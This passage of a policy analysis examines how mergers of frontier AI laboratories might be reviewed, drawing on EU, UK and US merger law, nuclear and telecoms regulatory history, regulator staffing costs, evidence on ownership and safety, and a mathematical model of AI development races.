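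AI safety is not on the list. A government could present the theft of weights by a hostile state as a matter of public security. It would have more trouble making that argument about a domestic buyer that was merely likely to release a model too early. In that case, it would probably need the Commission's consent before acting.

Italy's intervention against UniCredit's bid for Banco BPM tested the limits of Article 21(4). In April 2025 the government issued an order requiring UniCredit, among other conditions, to end most of its business in Russia within nine months and to maintain Banco BPM's ratio of loans to deposits for five years. The Commission approved the merger itself in June, on condition that UniCredit sold 209 branches. In July an Italian court struck down part of the government's conditions, and two days later the Commission told Italy that the order might breach Article 21.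 UniCredit withdrew its bid the following week, blaming the uncertainty. In November the Commission opened a wider case against Italy over its use of these powers in banking.

So UniCredit did not get one clear answer, even though the rules set an order of precedence. The Commission could object to the government's conditions only after the government had imposed them, and a bid with an expiry date could not wait for the legal dispute to end. A similar dispute arose in 2021, when Hungary vetoed an Austrian insurer's purchase of a Hungarian business. The Commission ruled in February 2022 that the veto was unlawful, but by then the buyer had agreed to give the Hungarian state a 45% share in the business.

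### Mergers meant to reduce racing

So far the safety regulator's advice has mostly been a reason to stop a deal, but it could also support one if the regulator believed that a merger would stop two laboratories from racing each other. That belief is disputed, but an authority required to consider the argument would need the legal power to accept it.

OpenAI made a similar promise in its 2018 charter. It was concerned that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence could become a race without time for safety precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building such a system first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, so the charter does not specify whether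 assistance would mean lending staff, handing over weights and computing power, or merging the companies. It also gives no outside body a role in judging whether the other project deserves help.

Combining two leading laboratories has been suggested at least once. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, Reuters reported that the board had approached Anthropic about a merger. The companies did not merge, and the reports do not establish that the board wanted to slow a race.

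Nobody in the United States could approve such a merger on safety grounds. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could decide not to sue, but state attorneys general and private parties could still bring their own cases. In court, the companies would argue that competition between them was dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this kind of argument in 1978, when a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Court held that the law "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". That case concerned an agreement between competitors, so it applies even more directly to companies that promise to stop competing without merging.

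The Defense Production Act offers a narrow exception to antitrust law for agreements between companies. The president can invite companies to cooperate for national defence, and they gain a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under the agreement. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. Companies used such an agreement in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. Two laboratories might use one to share security measures, or perhaps to agree on a slower pace of development, but the act provides no power to approve a merger.

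The Commission could approve a merger of this kind only if customers in the affected markets gained enough from it. A government could not use Article 21(4) to lift a Commission prohibition, because the article only allows governments to add obstacles to a merger.

A British minister has the clearest power. Besides the security regime, the Enterprise Act 2002 lets a minister intervene in a merger on a few listed public-interest grounds. The CMA advises the minister, who must accept its findings on competition but may decide that a listed ground outweighs them. The government can add a ground with Parliament's approval. It added the stability of the financial system in October 2008 so that Lloyds TSB could buy the failing bank HBOS, although the Office of Fair Trading, a predecessor of the CMA, had warned that the deal could harm competition. A minister could try to add the prevention of AI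 catastrophes, but the companies would still need to get through the American and European reviews.

The companies should also have to show that the merger would slow them down. If two laboratories merge because they fear a third, their combined chips and staff may let them go faster. The deciding authority could make approval depend on an enforceable release schedule, and it should ask whether a rule for the whole industry would slow development as well. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act and CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow, two developers would have much less reason to merge to be cautious.

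### Capture and political favour

The strongest objection to this approach is that a company seeking a favourable decision has only one authority to win over. An agency that deals with the same few companies every year may come to share their view of what is reasonable, which is known as regulatory capture. Critics long accused the Interstate Commerce Commission, the STB's predecessor, of protecting the railways from competition. But its record on mergers was mixed, and in 1986 it refused to let Santa Fe and Southern Pacific merge. In 2000 the STB suspended all large mergers for 15 months while it wrote the stricter rules.

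Political pressure is a more immediate worry, because under a system with one decision-maker the president needs to influence only one agency. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Robert Primus, an STB member who had cast the only vote against the previous large railway merger. The following month the president said that Union Pacific's deal sounded good to him, and in October the White House named the company as a donor to its new ballroom. None of this proves that the president has influenced the case, and the unanimous rejection of the first application suggests that the remaining members had not already decided to approve the merger.

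Ministers are more open to this pressure, because weighing political interests is part of their work. German law lets the economics minister approve a merger that the competition authority has prohibited, if the merger benefits the economy as a whole or serves an overriding public interest. In March 2016 Sigmar Gabriel used this power to let the supermarket chain Edeka buy a smaller competitor, Kaiser's Tengelmann, on condition that it protected jobs. The Monopolies Commission, an expert body that must advise the minister in such cases, had recommended refusal, and its chairman resigned in protest. That July a court in Düsseldorf suspended the approval, partly because Gabriel had held talks with the companies without recording them in the file. The competitors who had brought the case later settled and withdrew it, and the sale went ahead.

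The court could intervene because competitors had a right to challenge the decision, and outsiders could see from the published advice how far the minister had departed from it. An AI law with one deciding authority would need both safeguards. The safety regulator and the competition authority would publish their advice before the decision, with any security secrets removed, and the deciding authority would have to answer, point by point, any advice it rejected. Competitors and the advising bodies could then challenge the decision in court before the model weights were transferred.

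Britain's experience with the merger of Lloyds and HBOS suggests that publication and court review can keep a minister's decision open and lawful but can't ensure that it is wise. The competition advice was public, and a group of Scottish customers and investors challenged the minister's decision to allow the merger before a tribunal. They lost because the minister had acted within his powers. Taxpayers then had to put about £20 billion into the merged bank, much of it because of HBOS's bad loans. The minister may still have been right to prefer the merger to a collapse during a financial crisis.

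## Does a second competition review waste resources? The nuclear and telecoms record

Under a public-interest test, the safety regulator would study competition even when a competition authority was already doing so. Critics see this as paying two agencies to do one job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came to the same view of its own competition reviews and spent years getting rid of its duty to conduct them. In US telecommunications, the specialist regulator still reviews mergers alongside the Justice Department.

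### Why Congress gave the job to a nuclear regulator

Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954. Because taxpayers had paid for much of the technology, legislators wanted every kind of electricity company to benefit, but they feared that only the largest could afford to build a plant. Nuclear power was expected to be extremely cheap once a plant was running, so a large utility with a reactor could have gained a large cost advantage over its small neighbours.

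To be protected, a small town's utility needed both a share in the plant and the use of transmission lines, which the large utility often owned.

The 1954 law required a competition review, but only for commercial licences. For years the Atomic Energy Commission, the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), licensed civilian power plants as research facilities, so it held no reviews. Congress rewrote the rules in 1970, after a dispute described in the NRC's *Kansas Gas and Electric Company, et al* (1999). Supporters wanted a review before a plant was built and competitors were harmed. Opponents thought that the courts could deal with any abuse and that a special review would delay construction. The Atomic Energy Commission suggested reviewing plants twice, before construction and again before operation. Critics replied that a utility might then spend heavily on a plant and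 have to wait for permission to use it.

The compromise was section 105c of the Atomic Energy Act, which worked as follows.

1. A company that wanted to build a reactor sent the commission information about its market position, and the commission passed the application to the attorney general.
2. The attorney general had up to 180 days to give advice. According to Callan (1997), in *Status of Staff Actions on Standard Review Plans for Antitrust Reviews*, it took one of three forms: no hearing was necessary, the commission should hold one, or the applicant had already agreed to fix the problem.
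3. The commission considered the advice and decided whether the licensed activities would be inconsistent with the antitrust laws. It did not have to find that anyone had broken them.
4. If it found a problem, it could refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as a duty to carry a neighbour's power.
5. When the plant was ready to operate, there was a second review only if the company's activities had changed significantly. Under the test the commission adopted, the changes had to be the applicant's own doing and serious enough to need a remedy.

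These reviews led to competition conditions on about a quarter of operating licences, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Standard Review Plan on Transfer and Amendment of Antitrust License Conditions*. WML Associates, which submitted a brief in the Wolf Creek case discussed below, claimed that the conditions had saved weaker companies millions of dollars without delaying a single construction permit or operating licence. The share of licences with conditions is good evidence that the early reviews found problems to correct, but because the attorney general was advising on every application, it does not show that only a specialist regulator could have corrected them.

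The commission also found ways to limit the work. In *Antitrust Review Procedures* (1979), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission dropped or reduced the filing requirements for very small applicants. It told Congress that reactor applicants with no more than 200 megawatts of generating capacity no longer had to file competition information unless the commission asked for it. It also moved to let two senior staff directors, instead of the commissioners, decide whether a company's activities had changed significantly.

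### The Wolf Creek case

Section 105c did not mention sales of plants already running, but the NRC's staff reviewed them using their own version of the "significant changes" test. By 1997 the agency was supporting bills to repeal its competition duties, and that year it stopped reviewing indirect transfers.

The remaining reviews ended with a dispute over Wolf Creek, a reactor in Kansas. Two utilities, Kansas Gas and Electric and Kansas City Power and Light, each owned 47%. In October 1998 they asked to transfer their interests to a new company, Westar Energy. KEPCo, a cooperative that owned the other 6%, objected in February 1999 that the transfer would damage competition, and asked for a hearing.

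The commissioners used the case to ask whether they should hold these reviews at all. They invited briefs from anyone interested, including the American Antitrust Institute, which wanted the reviews to continue. In June 1999 they dismissed KEPCo's request.

Their legal reasoning rested on the wording and history of the statute:

- The act lists transferring and acquiring a plant among the activities that need a licence. Section 105c requires a competition review only for applications to construct or operate one.
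- The "significant changes" test compares a company's activities with those at the time of the construction permit. That comparison makes little sense for a plant that has since passed a second review and may have been running for decades.
- The congressional committee that drafted the 1970 changes explained that they covered "initial" applications. A federal appeals court had relied on this history in 1993, when it agreed that the NRC could renew a licence without a competition review.

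Publicly owned utilities pointed out that a company could avoid review by getting someone else to build a plant and then buying it. The commissioners thought such a scheme very unlikely and said the Justice Department or an injured competitor could sue if it happened. They concluded that the act "does not require or even authorize" competition reviews when an operating plant changes hands.

The commissioners' second reason is more useful to people drafting a new AI law. They would have stopped the reviews even if the act had allowed them, as "not a sensible use of our limited resources". They argued that other agencies were already doing the work and that the NRC needed its staff to protect the public from radiation.

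Their argument about duplication relied on three changes since 1970. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of large acquisitions in advance, and sales of nuclear plants had always been large enough to qualify. A 1992 law strengthened the power of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to order a utility to carry other companies' power. In 1996 FERC required utilities to offer transmission to everyone on published, non-discriminatory terms. Small utilities could then get from FERC much of what they had once needed from a reactor licence.

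The commissioners acknowledged that their legal test was broader in theory than ordinary antitrust law, because it did not require an actual violation. But they found it hard to imagine a case that would fail only their test.

The order gives no figures for how many people worked on these reviews or for how long. The claim about scarce staff may have been right, but readers can't check it from the order.

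### From the order to the repeal

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then changed its regulations so that companies no longer had to file competition information when they sold an operating plant. The agency stressed in *Antitrust Review Authority* (2000) that its reading of the statute and its policy argument each justified the decision on its own, so a court that rejected one could still have upheld the rule on the other.

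Commenters on the rule divided according to their interests. Utilities and their trade association supported it, and most of them stood to save money and time. The opponents included public power companies, which had benefited from the conditions, and the American Antitrust Institute. Citizens Awareness Network, a campaign group, argued that competition and consolidation could lead owners to cut costs and overwork their staff, and that the rule would leave gaps in safety oversight. The NRC replied that it would still check the safety and finances of every buyer, and could do so better with the staff the rule freed up.

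The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Amends Regulations Clarifying Antitrust Information Reporting Requirements* (2000) presented the change to the public as removing a duplicate review. It named four federal agencies, as well as state utility commissions, that could do the review instead.

KEPCo's case shows what a small competitor lost. It had asked the NRC to strengthen the old competition conditions before Westar took over. Cyr and Travers (1999) explained in *Clarification of Regulations and Guidance to Explicitly Limit Which Types of Applications* that the agency's staff advised against this because judging the request would have required the competition review the commissioners had just ruled out. The parties eventually settled.

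Applications to build new reactors needed a competition review until Congress abolished it in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a rule that October to carry out the change, according to its *Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations and Elimination of Antitrust Reviews; Correction* (2008). The agency had first supported repeal at least eight years earlier. Legislators who give an AI regulator a duty to judge competition should expect that duty to last a long time, even if the regulator comes to think it pointless.

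### What the nuclear case proves about duplication

After the NRC withdrew, a sale of nuclear plants still went through more than one competition review. Lessy (1999), in *Comments on Proposed Rule Clarifying NRC's Antitrust Review Authority*, counted at least three other federal agencies that would examine the same deal. He was a lawyer for a company that operated reactors, so he had a reason to emphasise the overlap. He wrote that FERC used the Justice Department's and FTC's own merger guidelines to decide whether a deal would harm competition, and that it could attach conditions or refuse approval.

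So the electricity industry still had a specialist regulator that judged mergers, as well as the general enforcers. It lost only a third reviewer, whose expertise was in reactors. This is a stronger argument for keeping competition questions away from safety engineers than for having only one competition review.

The proposed merger of Exelon and PSEG, two utilities with large nuclear fleets, shows how the new division of work operated. Two federal agencies reviewed the merger's effect on competition without the NRC, and they asked for different things. FERC approved the deal in 2005. A year later the Justice Department agreed to it only if the companies sold six power plants. The companies abandoned the merger in September 2006, after failing to reach an agreement with regulators in New Jersey.

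How much of the NRC's argument carries over to AI depends on whether the other protections exist.

| What the NRC relied on | Electricity in 1999 | Frontier AI in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Competition review before the sale | The Justice Department and FTC received advance notice of every plant sale | They receive it for the purchase of a large laboratory, but may not for a copy of its weights |
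| A specialist that judges mergers | FERC | None |
| Access to facilities that competitors need | Utilities had to carry competitors' power on published terms | No general duty to rent chips or supply models to competitors |
| A safety regulator with too few staff | The NRC said so, without figures | The government testing bodies are small and have many other tasks |

The NRC's argument holds up well for the sale of a whole frontier laboratory. The competition authorities would hear about the deal before it closed and would certainly investigate it, so an AI safety regulator that repeated their study of market shares and prices would add little.

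The lack of a duty to supply competitors is a bigger difference. Suppose a cloud company buys a frontier developer and gives it the best chips while smaller laboratories wait. A court could block the purchase or impose conditions, but if the deal went through without conditions, the smaller laboratories would have no equivalent of FERC to complain to and would have to bring an antitrust case, which could take years. When the NRC withdrew, KEPCo still had FERC, which had powers over transmission.

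A rule on access to computing power could close this gap, and either a competition authority or a separate technical regulator could enforce it. There is no obvious reason to give enforcement to the people who test models for dangerous capabilities, unless only they understand the chips and contracts involved. Even then, they could advise the enforcing agency instead.

### Two reviews of the same telecoms merger

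The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, never made the NRC's choice. A company that takes over a phone network or a broadcaster usually acquires its licences too, and the FCC must approve the transfer. Under the Communications Act of 1934, it has to find that the transfer serves the public interest. The Justice Department reviews the same deal under ordinary merger law.

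| | Justice Department | FCC |
|---|---|---|
| What it considers | The effect on competition | Competition, along with matters such as rural service, use of the airwaves and variety in broadcasting |
| Who has to prove the case | The department, in court | The companies |
| How it stops a deal | It asks a court to block it | It sends the application to an administrative hearing, and companies usually give up at that point |
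| Time limit | Statutory waiting periods | An informal target of 180 days, which the FCC can pause |

Critics have attacked this overlap for decades. In February 2000, most members of a committee that advised the Justice Department on competition policy thought overlapping reviews of mergers in regulated industries were usually a defect. They wanted the Justice Department and the FTC to have sole charge of judging competition. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission cited the committee in support of its own rule and summarised the problems the committee had identified. Companies pay to defend a deal twice, on two timetables, and may get two different answers. Agencies spend scarce money on the same analysis, and the waste is worse if the specialist regulator can ignore the competition authority's conclusions.

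The committee also heard from William Kovacic, a competition scholar who later chaired the FTC. He thought the FCC and FERC would need far more money and experience to match the skills of the antitrust agencies. This is a serious objection to giving an AI safety regulator the task of competition review, because the FCC had been regulating its industry for more than 60 years and, in his view, still had not caught up. The committee had some interest in the outcome, though, because it was advising a department that would gain power if the government followed its advice.

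In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, which Congress had created to review competition law, took a similar position. It recommended that the antitrust agency do the competition analysis for mergers in regulated industries and that the regulator not repeat it. The regulator could still apply its own standard to everything else. An AI law could easily follow this advice by having the safety regulator take the competition authority's findings as given and spend its time on security and model testing.

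Defenders of the FCC reply that it and the Justice Department judge deals by different standards. Jonathan Sallet, then the FCC's general counsel, argued in 2014 that the commission's public-interest standard is broader than the antitrust test and that the companies bear the burden of meeting it. The FCC can refuse a deal whose benefits are doubtful, while the Justice Department would have to prove to a judge that the deal was harmful.

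The FCC's technical knowledge can also help the Justice Department. In 2011 AT&T tried to buy T-Mobile, a smaller mobile network. The Justice Department sued to block the deal in August, and in November FCC staff published a long report that challenged the companies' claims about investment and jobs. AT&T dropped the deal in December. The department might have won without the FCC, but the companies faced two expert agencies that disbelieved the same claims.

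### How much time the second review adds

The dates of six large deals give a rough idea of the delay.

| Deal | Announced | Justice Department finished | FCC approved | Extra wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBC and Ameritech | May 1998 | March 1999 | October 1999 | More than 6 months |
| Bell Atlantic and GTE | July 1998 | May 1999 | June 2000 | About 13 months |
| XM and Sirius | February 2007 | March 2008 | July 2008 | 4 months |
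| Comcast and NBC Universal | December 2009 | January 2011 | January 2011 | None |
| T-Mobile and Sprint | April 2018 | July 2019 | November 2019 | About 3 months |
| T-Mobile and UScellular | May 2024 | July 2025 | July 2025 | 1 day |

These were big and mostly controversial mergers, so they are weak evidence about routine ones. In some cases, the extra wait also overstates the delay caused by duplicate competition analysis. Bell Atlantic and GTE waited so long partly because GTE's internet business did not fit the limits that telecoms law placed on Bell Atlantic's long-distance services. Someone would have had to resolve that conflict even if the FCC had not reviewed competition. T-Mobile and Sprint could not have closed their merger in November 2019 anyway, because a group of states had sued to stop it.

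In the Comcast case, the two agencies worked closely together and announced their decisions on the same day. The review took more than 13 months, but the second agency did not delay it. When agencies share documents and a timetable, most of the cost of a second review is agency spending and the companies' legal fees. A four-month wait matters more to a frontier laboratory than a second set of legal bills.

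Companies may also have to make concessions in a second review, as XM and Sirius, the only two satellite radio companies in the country, did when they merged. The Justice Department's competition experts found no case against the merger and closed their inquiry without asking for any changes. The FCC then obtained a three-year limit on prices and a promise to set aside channels for educational and minority programming. Listeners may have gained from the price limit, but the companies had to negotiate it with an agency that could make them wait.

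### The disputed conditions of 2025

The FCC's public-interest test became more controversial in 2025 under chairman Brendan Carr. Verizon wanted to buy Frontier, a broadband company, for $20 billion. On 15 May, Verizon told the FCC that it would end its diversity, equity and inclusion programmes, and the FCC approved the purchase the next day. T-Mobile made a similar commitment in July, shortly before the FCC approved its purchase of UScellular.

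Later that month the FCC approved the sale of Paramount, which owns the broadcaster CBS, to the film company Skydance. Skydance had promised to have no such diversity programmes and to appoint an ombudsman to examine complaints of bias at CBS. Carr welcomed these promises. Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against the deal, regarded them as government interference in a newsroom.

None of these promises had much to do with competition, so they are weak evidence that a second competition review is wasteful. They are much stronger evidence that a regulator gains leverage when it can base its approval on anything that affects the "public interest". An AI law could reduce that leverage by allowing the regulator to consider only safety and competition.

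### The size of the agencies

The NRC's complaint about scarce staff would apply to most AI safety bodies. The UK AI Security Institute said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. The European AI Office reported more than 125 staff around the same time. In the United States, Congress allowed up to $10 million in 2024 for the institute that later became CAISI.

Competition authorities are larger, but they have many more companies to watch. The FTC had about 1,300 employees at the start of 2025 and planned to cut that to about 1,100. Its budget of around $426 million also paid for consumer protection. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division had a budget of $233 million in 2024. The two agencies received notice of 1,805 transactions in fiscal 2023 and opened in-depth inquiries into 37, about 2%. The European Commission's competition department has roughly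 900 staff and receives between 350 and 400 merger notifications in a typical year. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority had about 1,000 staff before it announced a cut of around a tenth in 2025.

One more frontier AI case would hardly change the workload of an agency that already screens 1,800 deals, but it could occupy much of a safety body with a hundred specialists. The competition authorities also employ economists who can estimate the effects of a merger, whereas a safety regulator would have to recruit them.

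### An estimate of the staff time

No AI regulator has yet held a review of this kind, so any estimate of the resources it would use must rest on assumptions. The illustrative estimate below uses team sizes chosen to be plausible and assumes five reviews a year, four ordinary and one contested. One person-year is one employee working full-time for a year.

- An ordinary safety review takes four people three months, or 1 person-year. A contested one takes ten people six months, or 5 person-years.
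- A full competition analysis adds three people for three months in an ordinary case, or 0.75 person-years. In a contested case it adds 20 people for a year, because they must read the companies' internal documents, interview customers and prepare for court.
- If the regulator uses the competition authority's findings instead, it needs one person for a month in an ordinary case and two people for a year in a contested one.
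- Each person-year costs $250,000, including equipment and office costs.

| What the regulator does | Four ordinary reviews | One contested review | Total person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 4 | 5 | 9 | $2.3 million |
| Safety, using the competition authority's findings | 4.3 | 7 | 11.3 | $2.8 million |
| Safety and its own competition analysis | 7 | 25 | 32 | $8 million |

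On these assumptions, a body with 125 staff would use about 7% of them for safety reviews alone, and about 26% if it analysed competition too. Unless the body hired more people, analysing competition would take staff away from testing models and inspecting security. The full cost of $8 million would have used most of the $10 million that Congress allowed for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, but only 8% of the $100 million a year in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act draft.

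Nearly all the difference comes from the contested case. If all five reviews were ordinary, the regulator would need 5 person-years for safety and 8.75 with competition included. If the contested competition analysis took half as many people, the total would fall from 32 to 22. A regulator can't hire 20 merger specialists when a difficult deal arrives and dismiss them a year later. It would have to keep a permanent team that was sometimes idle, or borrow people from the competition authority, which would need them for the same case.

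The estimate counts the safety regulator's competition analysis as an extra cost to the public because the competition authority would do one too. If legislators gave the whole job to the safety regulator, the authority would save a similar amount of work, so the public would lose less money. But the safety regulator would still have to develop a skill that the authority already has.

Using the competition authority's findings takes only about 2 person-years more than ignoring competition altogether. In that time, the safety regulator could tell the authority which laboratories really compete at the frontier, and learn from it whether a proposed remedy would put model weights in a new company's hands. That seems a much better use of staff time than a second full analysis.

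### Charging the developers

The scarcity of regulators' resources is partly a choice, because a legislature can make the industry pay. The NRC recovers nearly all of its budget from the companies it regulates. It charges for reviews by the hour, at $318 for most work in fiscal year 2025. Companies that notify the US competition agencies of a merger also pay a fee, which was $2.39 million for the largest deals in 2025.

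Even the $8 million arrangement, spread over the five reviews in the estimate, would cost $1.6 million per deal, which a buyer of a frontier laboratory would barely notice. An annual levy would suit the regulator better than a charge for each sale, because the regulator must pay its staff even in years without sales. If five to ten developers split the whole $100 million proposed for CAISI, each would pay $10 million to $20 million a year. The companies Ball and Ramakrishnan had in mind spend more than $1 billion a year on research and could afford that, but the law might need to charge smaller developers less.

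The law would also have to let the regulator keep the fees, because fees that go to the treasury don't help an understaffed agency. In 2024 Congress capped the Antitrust Division's budget at $233 million even though merger fees were expected to bring in more.

A levy paid by so few companies puts political pressure on the regulator. If one company provides a fifth of the regulator's income, officials may hesitate to restrict its business or to refuse a merger that would keep it solvent. Legislators could reduce this pressure by fixing the total budget in advance and dividing it among whichever developers remain, so that losing one would not leave the regulator short of money.

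The regulator also needs people who can judge whether a data centre is secure enough for a frontier model, and money is a poor substitute for them. It has to compete with developers for this small group, usually while offering government salaries. With enough fees, it could pay an economist to repeat the Justice Department's work but might still have nobody to inspect the buyer's servers.

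## Do ownership and market concentration affect safety?

The case for a safety-only review depends on the claim that ownership affects safety, while the case for letting a safety regulator judge competition depends partly on the claim that the number of developers also affects it. Evidence for one claim does not prove the other. A careless buyer can make a laboratory less safe however many competitors it has, and a merger of two careful firms might still change how their rivals behave.

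Frontier AI laboratories change hands too rarely for anyone to measure statistically how ownership or market concentration affects safety. The best evidence on ownership comes from nuclear power and nursing homes, and the argument about concentration relies mainly on mathematical models.

### Reactors sold to independent owners

Around the year 2000, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut spending on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the change in safety at these reactors with the change at the reactors that utilities kept. For example, if unsafe events fell by three a year at the sold reactors and by two a year at the others, this method would attribute a fall of one a year to the sale.

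She found that safety had, if anything, improved. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer of the unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction, and their workers received less radiation. Such events are rare, so the estimates are imprecise. The reactors also ran more of the time after the sales, so reduced use does not explain the improvement.

Hausman thinks the reason is profit. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so an owner who sells at market prices loses a lot of money whenever it stops. A utility that could pass its costs on to customers had less to lose from a shutdown. Good maintenance prevents both shutdowns and accidents.

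The size of the improvement is disputed. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market Deregulation and Nuclear Safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. When they left out 2008 and 2009, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Hausman replied in a published *Comment* (2019). Even Lei and Tsai's figures show no sign that the sales made reactors more dangerous.

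The cause of any improvement is also hard to identify, because the sales changed more than who owned the reactors. Most nuclear companies had owned one or two reactors before the sales. Afterwards, the three largest controlled more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity, according to Davis and Wolfram's *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*. The new owners, the market prices or the experience of running a larger fleet could each have helped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also had to consent to every transfer, so the results cover only buyers that had passed its review.

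### Nursing homes bought by private equity

Private equity funds buy companies, often with borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit a few years later. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied what happened when such funds bought American nursing homes. Their data covered about 12,400 for-profit homes between 2000 and 2017, including 1,674 that funds bought. The data also covered 4.2 million patients who came for short stays under Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people.

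In a simple before-and-after comparison with other homes, the share of patients who died during their stay or in the following 90 days rose by only 0.3 percentage points, about 2% of the average death rate. But the homes also began to admit healthier patients after the purchase, which would hide a decline in care.

To deal with this, the researchers used the fact that patients usually choose a nursing home near where they live. They compared patients who happened to live closer to a home owned by private equity with those who lived closer to another home. By this comparison, going to a private-equity home raised the death rate by 11% of its average, or roughly one or two extra deaths per 100 patients. Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2024) report the same 11% in the peer-reviewed version.

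The homes' records suggest how this happened. Nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, spent 3% fewer hours per patient, although the number of registered nurses rose. Interest payments more than tripled. The effect on deaths remained when the researchers looked only at the largest chains, whose size had not changed, so it came from the type of owner and not from small homes joining big companies. However, the funds chose which homes to buy, and Gupta and colleagues accept that other homes might have responded differently to being bought.

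### Why the results differ

An owner's incentive to maintain safety depends on how much money the owner loses when safety fails. A nuclear reactor that breaks down earns nothing, and the regulator can order it to stay shut. But the average nursing home receives 75% of its revenue from the government, and its patients have trouble judging the care, so it can cut staff without losing much income.

A frontier developer is in both positions. If its chatbot gives bad answers, the developer will want to fix it because customers can go elsewhere. If someone steals its model weights and uses them to attack third parties, the developer can keep selling the same product. The incentives for weight security are therefore closer to those for nursing care than to those for reactor maintenance, unless a regulator can make the theft as expensive for the developer as a shutdown is for a power company. Hausman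 says that her result depends on a strong safety regulator, because limited liability leaves a company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. She also warns that the result may not hold for an owner about to close a plant.

These studies support a safety-only review that looks at the buyer's finances as well as its technical skill. In the nursing homes, quality fell most where the company had large debts. A buyer that borrowed heavily to pay for a frontier laboratory would face similar pressure to cut whatever its customers do not notice.

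Neither study shows that officials could have identified the bad buyers in advance, and neither measures catastrophes. Hausman had to assume that reactors with fewer fires and malfunctions are also less likely to have a disaster. A similar assumption about AI would be harder to justify, because nobody knows which small failures precede a large one.

### What happened at AI developers

The evidence from AI developers is limited to a few episodes. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014, and reportedly agreed to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. DeepMind later spent years asking for more independence, until Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. A seller's conditions can therefore stop constraining the buyer, but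 this took eleven years, and military demand for AI changed greatly over that time.

Control of OpenAI shifted without a sale in November 2023, when Sam Altman returned within days of his dismissal and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. Six months later, OpenAI dissolved the team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people and moved its work to other teams. Less than a year earlier, it had promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His complaint concerned a longer period, so the change of directors may have had little to do with the problem he described.

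SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 is no better a test, because Elon Musk controlled both companies before and after it. The loss of safety engineers at Twitter was faster and better documented, but Twitter was not a frontier developer. These cases justify asking a buyer what it will do with the safety staff and the seller's promises, but they are far too few to show what buyers usually do.

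### How a race can reduce safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of developers competing to build the first very powerful AI system.

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called *µ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety.
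3. The team with the highest score wins. Its system works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions no longer matter.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. When teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if this value is 1 or more.

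Suppose there are two teams and both *µ* and *e* equal 1, so each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.5 to it, because the winner's system works half the time, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now 0.01 higher, so it loses 0.005. The gain and the loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to change its safety level.

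A third team upsets this balance. Each team now wins only a third of the time, so its own carelessness harms it less often, but it gains just as much from cutting safety. All three keep cutting until safety reaches one third. The risk of disaster rises from 50% with two teams to 67% with three and 80% with five.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the same model, gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. With two teams and the numbers above, the payoff is 0.25 each, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions. Both teams would therefore gain from a binding agreement to take them.

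### Which assumptions drive the result

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage them to merge. The table applies their formulas to several cases and shows how much this advice depends on the numbers chosen.

| *µ* | *e* | What the teams know | Risk with 2 teams | With 3 | With 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Nothing about capability | 50% | 67% | 80% |
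| 1 | 1 | Their own capability | 67% | 75% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | Nothing about capability | 0% | 33% | 60% |
| 5 | 0.5 | Their own capability | 3% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 10% | 14% | 22% |

Enmity between teams matters as much as the number of teams. Five teams with an enmity of 0.5 are safer than three with an enmity of 1 if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the risks are lower when skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, as it does when *µ* is 5. In that case, adding teams can even lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

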